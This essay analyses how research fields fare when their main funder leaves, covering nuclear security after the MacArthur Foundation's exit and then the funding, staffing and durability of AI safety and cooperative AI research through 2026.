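Nuclear security lost its largest private funder so recently that evaluators could interview people as the funder withdrew. The field's researchers and campaigners work to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons, mostly in think tanks, non-profits and universities. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, says in *Nuclear Challenges* that it provided $460 million for nuclear security over three decades. It committed $100 million to its last major programme in the field, which ran from 2015 to 2020.

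MacArthur had not founded the field, and became so important to it partly because other funders left. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) quotes a count of foundations making grants in international security, a somewhat wider subject, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. The Ford Foundation and the W. Alton Jones Foundation withdrew in the following decade.

Many of the seventy-five foundations were probably responding to the same fear of nuclear war, so they had the same reason to leave when the Cold War ended. A field with many separate funders can therefore appear to meet the second criterion, several independent sources of money, even though those funders may all leave together.

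*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates that MacArthur provided about $15 million of the $47 million that private donors spent each year on nuclear security, or 32%. MacArthur itself reportedly estimated its share at 45%, which may cover a narrower set of groups. Neither figure includes government spending.

MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field after a 2020 evaluation. Its grantees had done useful work, but the evaluators saw no clear route to the programme's goals, which included an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that people had worked on this problem since the 1960s and that expecting such a change within five to ten years could be unrealistic. The foundation gave its grantees about three years' notice and roughly $30 million in final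 grants.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes what followed, based on interviews with 68 people. Ten of the field's main organisations had received $12.8 million in flexible support while they looked for other money. Nearly half found some, though not necessarily enough to replace the funding they were losing. Most grantees were anxious but hopeful, a couple were confident, and a couple felt that their organisation or the field was in crisis.

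The effect on an organisation depended on how much of its budget had come from MacArthur. Tierney, the director of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said it lost $335,000 a year, but he told Inside Philanthropy that it was stable and would adjust. Toma had identified other groups with few major funders besides MacArthur, and these were in more danger.

New entrants seem to have suffered most, though the evidence comes from only a few grantees. They told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This is what one would expect when organisations protect their existing staff. The evaluators also found that the same people had led the field for decades. If recruits leave first, an organisation can keep publishing for years while losing the people who would have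 taken over.

Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" with very high confidence. Gross writes in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* (2026) that career opportunities have narrowed. Neither counts posts before and after MacArthur left. The evaluation's interviews ended in July 2024, so they couldn't capture much of what happened after the last grants ran out.

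Other causes are hard to rule out. The Arms Control Association's *Who Will Lead the Effort to Reduce the Nuclear Threat?* (2025) describes cuts to federal staff and research grants in the same period. In California, the Middlebury Institute is closing its degree programmes, including one in nonproliferation and terrorism studies. WAMC (2025) reports that Middlebury College blamed falling enrolment and operating deficits, not the loss of a donor. The institute's nonproliferation research centre will continue, but the field will lose one of the places that trained new specialists.

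Replacement money arrived slowly. Toma expected the gap after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give around $10 million. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* reports that the Future Fund had planned to fill the gap with about that much. The Future Fund's money came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

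In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation (2025) announced a group of funders that would give up to $10.2 million over two years, or about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to provide. Carnegie, now the largest private funder, awarded $8.2 million to 20 organisations in January 2026, some of it through the new group (Carnegie Corporation, 2026).

So far the field seems to be shrinking but still active. Gross points out that it has survived a contraction before. After the Cold War, the wider field declined, but some arms control scholars kept their funding by recasting their work as a way to stop new countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons.

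### Comparing the cases

The table applies the five criteria to each field. "Partly" can describe very different degrees of success on a criterion, and anyone who knows how a field turned out will tend to choose scores that fit the outcome.

| Field | Newcomers paid by others | Independent money | Permanent posts and teaching | Shared standards | Output after main funder left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
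| Bioethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably; the donors' departure dates are unclear |
| Law and economics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cognitive science | Yes | Yes | Yes, largely in psychology | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear security | Partly | Partly, and less than before | Partly | Partly | Yes, with less money |
| Cryonics | Few | No | No | No | Untested |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Few | No | No | Partly | Untested |

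A field's survival is most closely associated with permanent posts. Medical schools, law schools and psychology departments had their own reasons to want people in the three most secure fields, and paid for their posts. Nuclear security has some university posts, but many of its specialists work for organisations that depend on grants. The Arms Control Association, for example, refuses money from the US government and relies almost entirely on foundations and individual supporters.

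The amount donors spent does not explain the difference. The early donors to bioethics probably spent less than MacArthur's $460 million, even allowing for inflation. A field also does not need to be unified to last, as cognitive science shows.

Permanent posts could be a result of a field's success as well as a cause, since universities are more likely to hire in a subject that is already doing well. The order of events helps a little to separate the two. Law schools had hired the new scholars before Olin closed, and medical schools required ethics courses only after donors had trained people to teach them. But in each case, something else may have attracted both donors and employers to the field.

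Six cases can also produce a convincing pattern by chance. Suppose a factor has no effect on survival and is present in half of all fields. The chance that it happens to match the outcome in all six cases is

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

That sounds small, but researchers usually consider many factors. Snodin and Kinniment recorded 29. If all 29 were irrelevant and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is

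1 − (63/64)²⁹ ≈ 37%.

The two failures are a particularly weak sample. Both made extraordinary promises and annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, and one of them is also among the failures in Snodin and Kinniment's study, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Historians rarely write about more ordinary failures, such as a research programme that lost its grants and quietly dissolved. A better study would list every new subject that a few large foundations announced in, say, the 1970s, and find out what became of each.

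## Whether AI safety and cooperative AI could outlast their present funders

Nobody can yet see how AI safety would fare without its main funder, because that funder keeps giving more. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The other four criteria give some idea of what would be left if it stopped.

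### Who works on AI safety

In September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. Some 600 worked on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and similar work. The total grew by 40% a year, but the technical side grew by only about 26% a year, and a wider search may explain some of the rest of the growth. If the field continued to grow at 20–40% a year, it had between 1,300 and 1,550 people by September 2026.

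These totals are rough because they rest on organisations' websites and a good deal of guesswork. They leave out people who do safety research in ordinary computer science departments or companies without calling it that. The count also lists only 10 technical researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which has about 18. Other errors make the totals too high, since some of the governance institutes spend most of their time on other questions about AI.

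Roughly a fifth of the technical researchers were in university groups, and about 15% worked for AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute employed another 8%. Most of the rest worked for non-profits and start-ups. The companies' share is probably higher now. The count included 40 safety researchers at Anthropic, which has since hired many of its fellows.

To outlast its founding funder, a field needs newcomers whom that funder doesn't pay. Company recruits and doctoral students on university stipends meet that requirement, but many people who change career do not. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career-transition grant programme to BlueDot Impact, along with money to run it. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to donors, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by 1 November, nearly all of them that year, at an average of about $7,200.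 Coefficient Giving had already promised BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, so it still pays for many of these newcomers indirectly.

Another source of funding for newcomers has shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, many of them to individuals, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025. The fund closed in August 2026, and its successor had not published any grants by November.

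### Where the money comes from

Manifund's estimates cover donors but not governments or the companies' own spending.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Donors it advises |
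| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, including investments |
| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100 million | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Several donors |
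| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Various |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to 54%, but funders in different rows share donors. Moskovitz put up $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. Tallinn supplied the rest of the main round and offered Lightcone $10 million. An organisation with grants from all three funders could therefore depend mostly on two people.

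FAR.AI, a research non-profit, is better protected than most against losing a funder. It secured over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and a university research centre. But two of the five are Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a third, an industry fund, seems to be winding down.

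Coefficient Giving is also trying to depend less on its founders. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped giving, some of these donors might continue. But if Coefficient Giving lost interest in AI safety, they would probably follow its advice and leave too.

Whether AI safety could absorb the loss of its main funder depends largely on two donors, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, that have not yet shown what they will give. If that funder had given nothing in 2026, the others would still have expected to give about $850 million, 50% more than all funders gave in 2025. But $450 million of this is uncertain. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological and computer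 security, but it had published no list of the grants by November. Longview has removed its $200 million target from its website. Without these two donors, the total is about $400 million, which is less than the field received in 2025.

Public money is growing from a small base. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international grant programme that began in July 2025 with over £15 million and now has £27 million. The institute has announced the programme's first 60 awards, which would average £450,000 if they used up the fund.

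Some of the Alignment Project's funding is private. The UK government reports that £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, came from OpenAI. The project also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund as backers, alongside public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia.

Canada and Germany have since promised more than $200 million to LawZero, the non-profit that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. In the United States, DARPA and the National Science Foundation are offering universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. Such awards could sustain AI safety research, as grants from several federal agencies sustained DNA nanotechnology, because professors can win them without a donor's help.

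### Money that grows faster than people

Donors expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of researchers has probably grown by less than 50%. Congress increased the NIH budget more slowly, doubling it over five years, and biomedicine still ended up with more trained scientists than permanent jobs.

Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations ready to use their money well, which takes time to arrange. The head of its AI safety grantmaking also thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to spend more on computing and to raise salaries, so staff numbers need not grow as fast as funding.

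Its largest grants nonetheless build organisations that will need similar sums again. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is roughly tripling its capacity and is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double the support it received over the previous four. When these grants end, very few other donors could replace them.

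The same $160 million could have gone into endowments. At a 4% return, it would produce $6.4 million a year, enough for about 25 professorships at $250,000 a year each. These would last indefinitely, much like the buildings and chairs that Rockefeller charities paid for in the 1920s. Universities hire slowly, though, and a funder who thinks the most important years will be over by 2030 has good reason to care less about durability, because a professor hired in 2028 would have little time to contribute. But if transformative AI takes 20 years, the field will have gained a few large institutes with no permanent income.

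### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost one large donor without warning. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). By September it had awarded $160 million. FTX failed that November, and the fund's leaders resigned together, saying the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants.

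AI was a fairly small part of the programme. According to its mid-2022 update, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, of which 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. These included $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell, up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students, and the prizes for the first Trojan Detection Challenge. Another $34 million went to the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety has recruited many people.

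Some grantees also risked losing money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits of all kinds without suing them. crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that the estate asked a court for permission to demand records from the center, which had received $6.5 million between May and September 2022.

Within weeks, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, invited applications from grantees who had never received their money and from others who wanted to set theirs aside for FTX's creditors. It later recorded $753,162 for individuals' career plans. It also gave $350,000 over three years to a University of Maryland group that studies how neural networks generalise.

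The rescuing funder, Open Philanthropy, itself lost almost half the value of its available assets during 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, paused most new commitments to reducing long-term risks. When the pause ended in January 2023, Open Philanthropy funded a smaller share of proposals than before, and Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, gave the fall in Meta's shares as one reason. Open Philanthropy's total giving still rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022, and by the end of 2023 the organization had recovered half its losses.

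AI safety kept growing after FTX failed, from about 400 people to 1,100 in three years. Nuclear security appears to have shrunk after MacArthur left, even though its grantees had three years' notice. But AI safety was in an easier position. FTX had been giving for less than nine months, so few organisations had depended on it for long, and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, stayed. ChatGPT was also released the month FTX failed, and would have attracted people and donors anyway. The episode is fair evidence that AI safety can survive losing a new donor, but almost no evidence about whether it could survive losing Coefficient Giving.

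### Donors who could lose their money together

In 2022 one donor disappeared and another lost almost half its assets, for mostly separate reasons. The donors of 2026 have more in common, because many of them have invested in or own shares of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round named Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the investors. The Center, now called Macroscopic, also invested in the second round, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. All four investors now fund AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, as Fortune reported in October 2026 when the company filed to go public.

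A simple formula shows how much this matters. Take *n* donors of equal size whose fortunes are equally volatile, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means that they move independently and 1 that they move in step. The group is as safe as a smaller number of unrelated donors:

equivalent number of unrelated donors = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between donors is 0.5, ten donors are as safe as 1.8 unrelated ones. Adding more donors of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of unrelated donors can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, and it will be lower for donors with other investments, such as Moskovitz, whose fortune came from Facebook.

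An index of chip-makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St, which gave a hint of the danger. Manifund's estimates for the year date from 1 November, halfway through the decline. Most of the 2026 grants were probably settled by then, so any cuts would show up in 2027. After the losses of 2022, Open Philanthropy kept giving but became more selective, and a similar response now would mean slower growth. Organisations that had hired in expectation of rapid growth would suffer most.

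One argument for letting donors' wealth rise and fall with AI is that donors would have the most to give when safety research is most urgent, if AI companies prosper because their systems are improving quickly. But shares can also fall because companies have borrowed too much to build data centres, even while the systems keep improving.

Some funders have protected themselves against undue influence, which is a separate problem. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, sometimes invest in for-profit AI companies for charitable reasons. They now give these shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so they have no financial interest in companies their policy grants might affect. Astralis accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees. A new Berlin fund has €50 million from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor,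 to spend over three to seven years, but his wealth may still depend partly on the same markets.

### University posts and shared standards

Permanent posts were the clearest difference between the fields that lasted and those that didn't, and here AI safety is only partly secure. It has groups at universities including Berkeley, MIT, Stanford, Cambridge and Peking University, and many of their leaders are computer science professors whose salaries don't depend on safety donors. But a department that hired someone for machine learning has no obligation to replace them with another safety researcher. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had run for 19 years, and New York University's alignment group both closed in 2024.

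Donors' support for academic work has been uneven. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on universities, and its AI2050 fellowships support established and early-career academics, but they cover AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for safety proposals in 2026 but had announced no winners by November, and the head of its safety programme had left for the OpenAI Foundation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses it. Coefficient Giving moved much faster, approving an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. The grant is for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

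Technical researchers can have their work judged at the main machine-learning conferences, whose reviewers don't answer to safety donors. This gives experimental work a shared standard that safety researchers did not have to build. Researchers agree less on more theoretical questions, such as whether anyone has solved the shutdown problem.

In much of the rest of the field, funders' advisers decide which work is good, and they do turn work down. One new fund received 581 applications in 2026 and funded 33, and another, for research on AI systems that accept correction, chose 8 of more than 100. Lightcone Commons relies on 15 part-time evaluators, several of them well-known writers on AI risk.

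This kind of judgement is fragile because it ends when the funding does. Donors' own concerns can also influence it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's organisers admitted that their 2026 process caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and that they had not passed on some of the grants the evaluators recommended. They have since set up a panel of nine outside organisations that can comment on disputed grants but not decide them. Unlike a journal editor, a grant evaluator often can't reject work without ending someone's salary.

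### Jobs inside the AI companies

AI companies might give AI safety researchers lasting work, as hospitals and medical schools did for bioethicists. They have more money than those institutions and, at present, are eager to hire. They need people to test models before release and to stop agents from misbehaving. Their safety staff can also study unreleased systems that academics may never see. Companies pay for this work from their own budgets, so the jobs would survive even if every donor on Manifund's list withdrew.

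The objection is that safety researchers study their employers' products and may conclude that a product should be delayed or abandoned. A company under pressure can reassign them, give them less computing power or stop them from publishing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

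Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that same week with a similar warning. People had left AI companies with such warnings before. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Their willingness to say so suggests that employees keep some independence, though it doesn't show that they can change what the company does.

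In an October letter to the companies' researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety teams are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the main aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources. Bengio also says that LawZero and similar groups lack people, so the letter is partly a recruitment appeal.

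Coefficient Giving makes a milder version of the same argument. It thinks many people at the leading companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. In September it launched Project Tailwind to fund them, with grants from $200,000 to over $200 million.

Leaving a company has a drawback for the field's durability that Bengio does not discuss. A researcher who moves from Anthropic to a non-profit becomes freer to criticise AI companies but starts to depend on donors, most likely Coefficient Giving. If all 90 or so company researchers in the 2025 count had moved, and each cost $500,000 a year, donors would have needed another $45 million a year. They could easily afford that in 2026, but they would have to keep paying it after a crash in AI shares, when the companies might have cut the same jobs anyway.

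A fall in AI shares would shrink company budgets and donors' fortunes together, which weakens the case for relying on companies to make up for lost donations. Public employers would be less exposed to such a fall. In 2025 the British, European and American government bodies for AI employed roughly 135 of the 1,100 people in the field. Demand for the field's work would be steadier still if laws required outside experts to test powerful models, because a company could not cancel the tests when they became inconvenient. Court rulings created similar demand for bioethics.

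### Cooperative AI as a separate case

Cooperative AI is much smaller than AI safety, and until recently it had one main donor. Its agenda comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Allan Dafoe and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published in December 2020. The paper proposed research on how AI systems can understand one another, communicate, make credible promises, and use institutions such as rules and reputations. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed, with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic, less than 1% of what donors expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone.

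The foundation's first major grant was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, who applies game theory to AI. According to the foundation's announcement, the laboratory received another $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The center was later renamed Macroscopic, so the two apparent funders were the same organization.

The foundation still started sensibly, by adding a subject to a place that already trained people, as the Olin Foundation did in law schools. Conitzer was already an established professor, and the laboratory's doctoral students enter through the university's computer science department. Game theorists and researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several AI systems interact, had conferences and standards long before 2020, and cooperative AI can use both. The 2025 count of technical safety researchers included only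 11 people in groups devoted to multi-agent alignment, 8 of them in Conitzer's laboratory, but many more academics could move into the subject without going far from their earlier work.

The foundation has since added doctoral fellowships and summer schools, and has helped run two contests at NeurIPS. In the Melting Pot contest of 2023, entrants trained agents to play simulated games with partners they had never met, in situations where selfish behaviour could leave everyone worse off. The Concordia contest of 2024 used language models instead, which had to negotiate and cooperate in written scenarios.

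People who entered both contests would be better evidence of a community than a large number of entries to either. That is a demanding test because the technology changed between the contests, and an agent trained for a simulated game is little use in a written negotiation. CASP's entrants could improve the same protein-prediction programs for decades. A contest that kept the same task for several years would give losing teams more reason to return, though in AI the task might be out of date by the third year.

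The best sign of independence from present funders is a June 2026 call for proposals offering up to $10 million (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, 2026). The foundation's partners are Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm and ARIA, a British government research agency. Awards go up to $300,000, or $1 million in a higher tier. This single round offers up to two-thirds as much as the foundation's original endowment.

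The new money could also change what the field studies. The call is about the dangers that arise when AI agents from many organisations interact. It covers realistic testing environments, research on how networks of agents fail, secure identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor large populations of agents. Some of this continues the 2020 agenda, especially the work on reputation and commitment. But much of it aims to prevent harm, and a researcher could win an award without studying how agents reach a fair bargain. Cognitive science narrowed in a similar way once psychology departments employed most of its researchers.

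Companies may pay for part of cooperative AI's original agenda, since a business that uses an AI agent to buy supplies will want one that can make deals and keep them. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve some of the problems and grants to cover the rest. A company has less reason to care whether its agent's deals are good for the other side, or to publish what it learns.

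Macroscopic's plans still matter a great deal. It intends to give as much as $100 million in 2026, over three times its 2025 total, but that covers all its interests, and cooperation between AI systems is only one. By November, the partners had not announced any awards from the joint call. The more telling result will come two or three years later, when the winners need new grants and either get them from a government agency or another donor, or return to Macroscopic.
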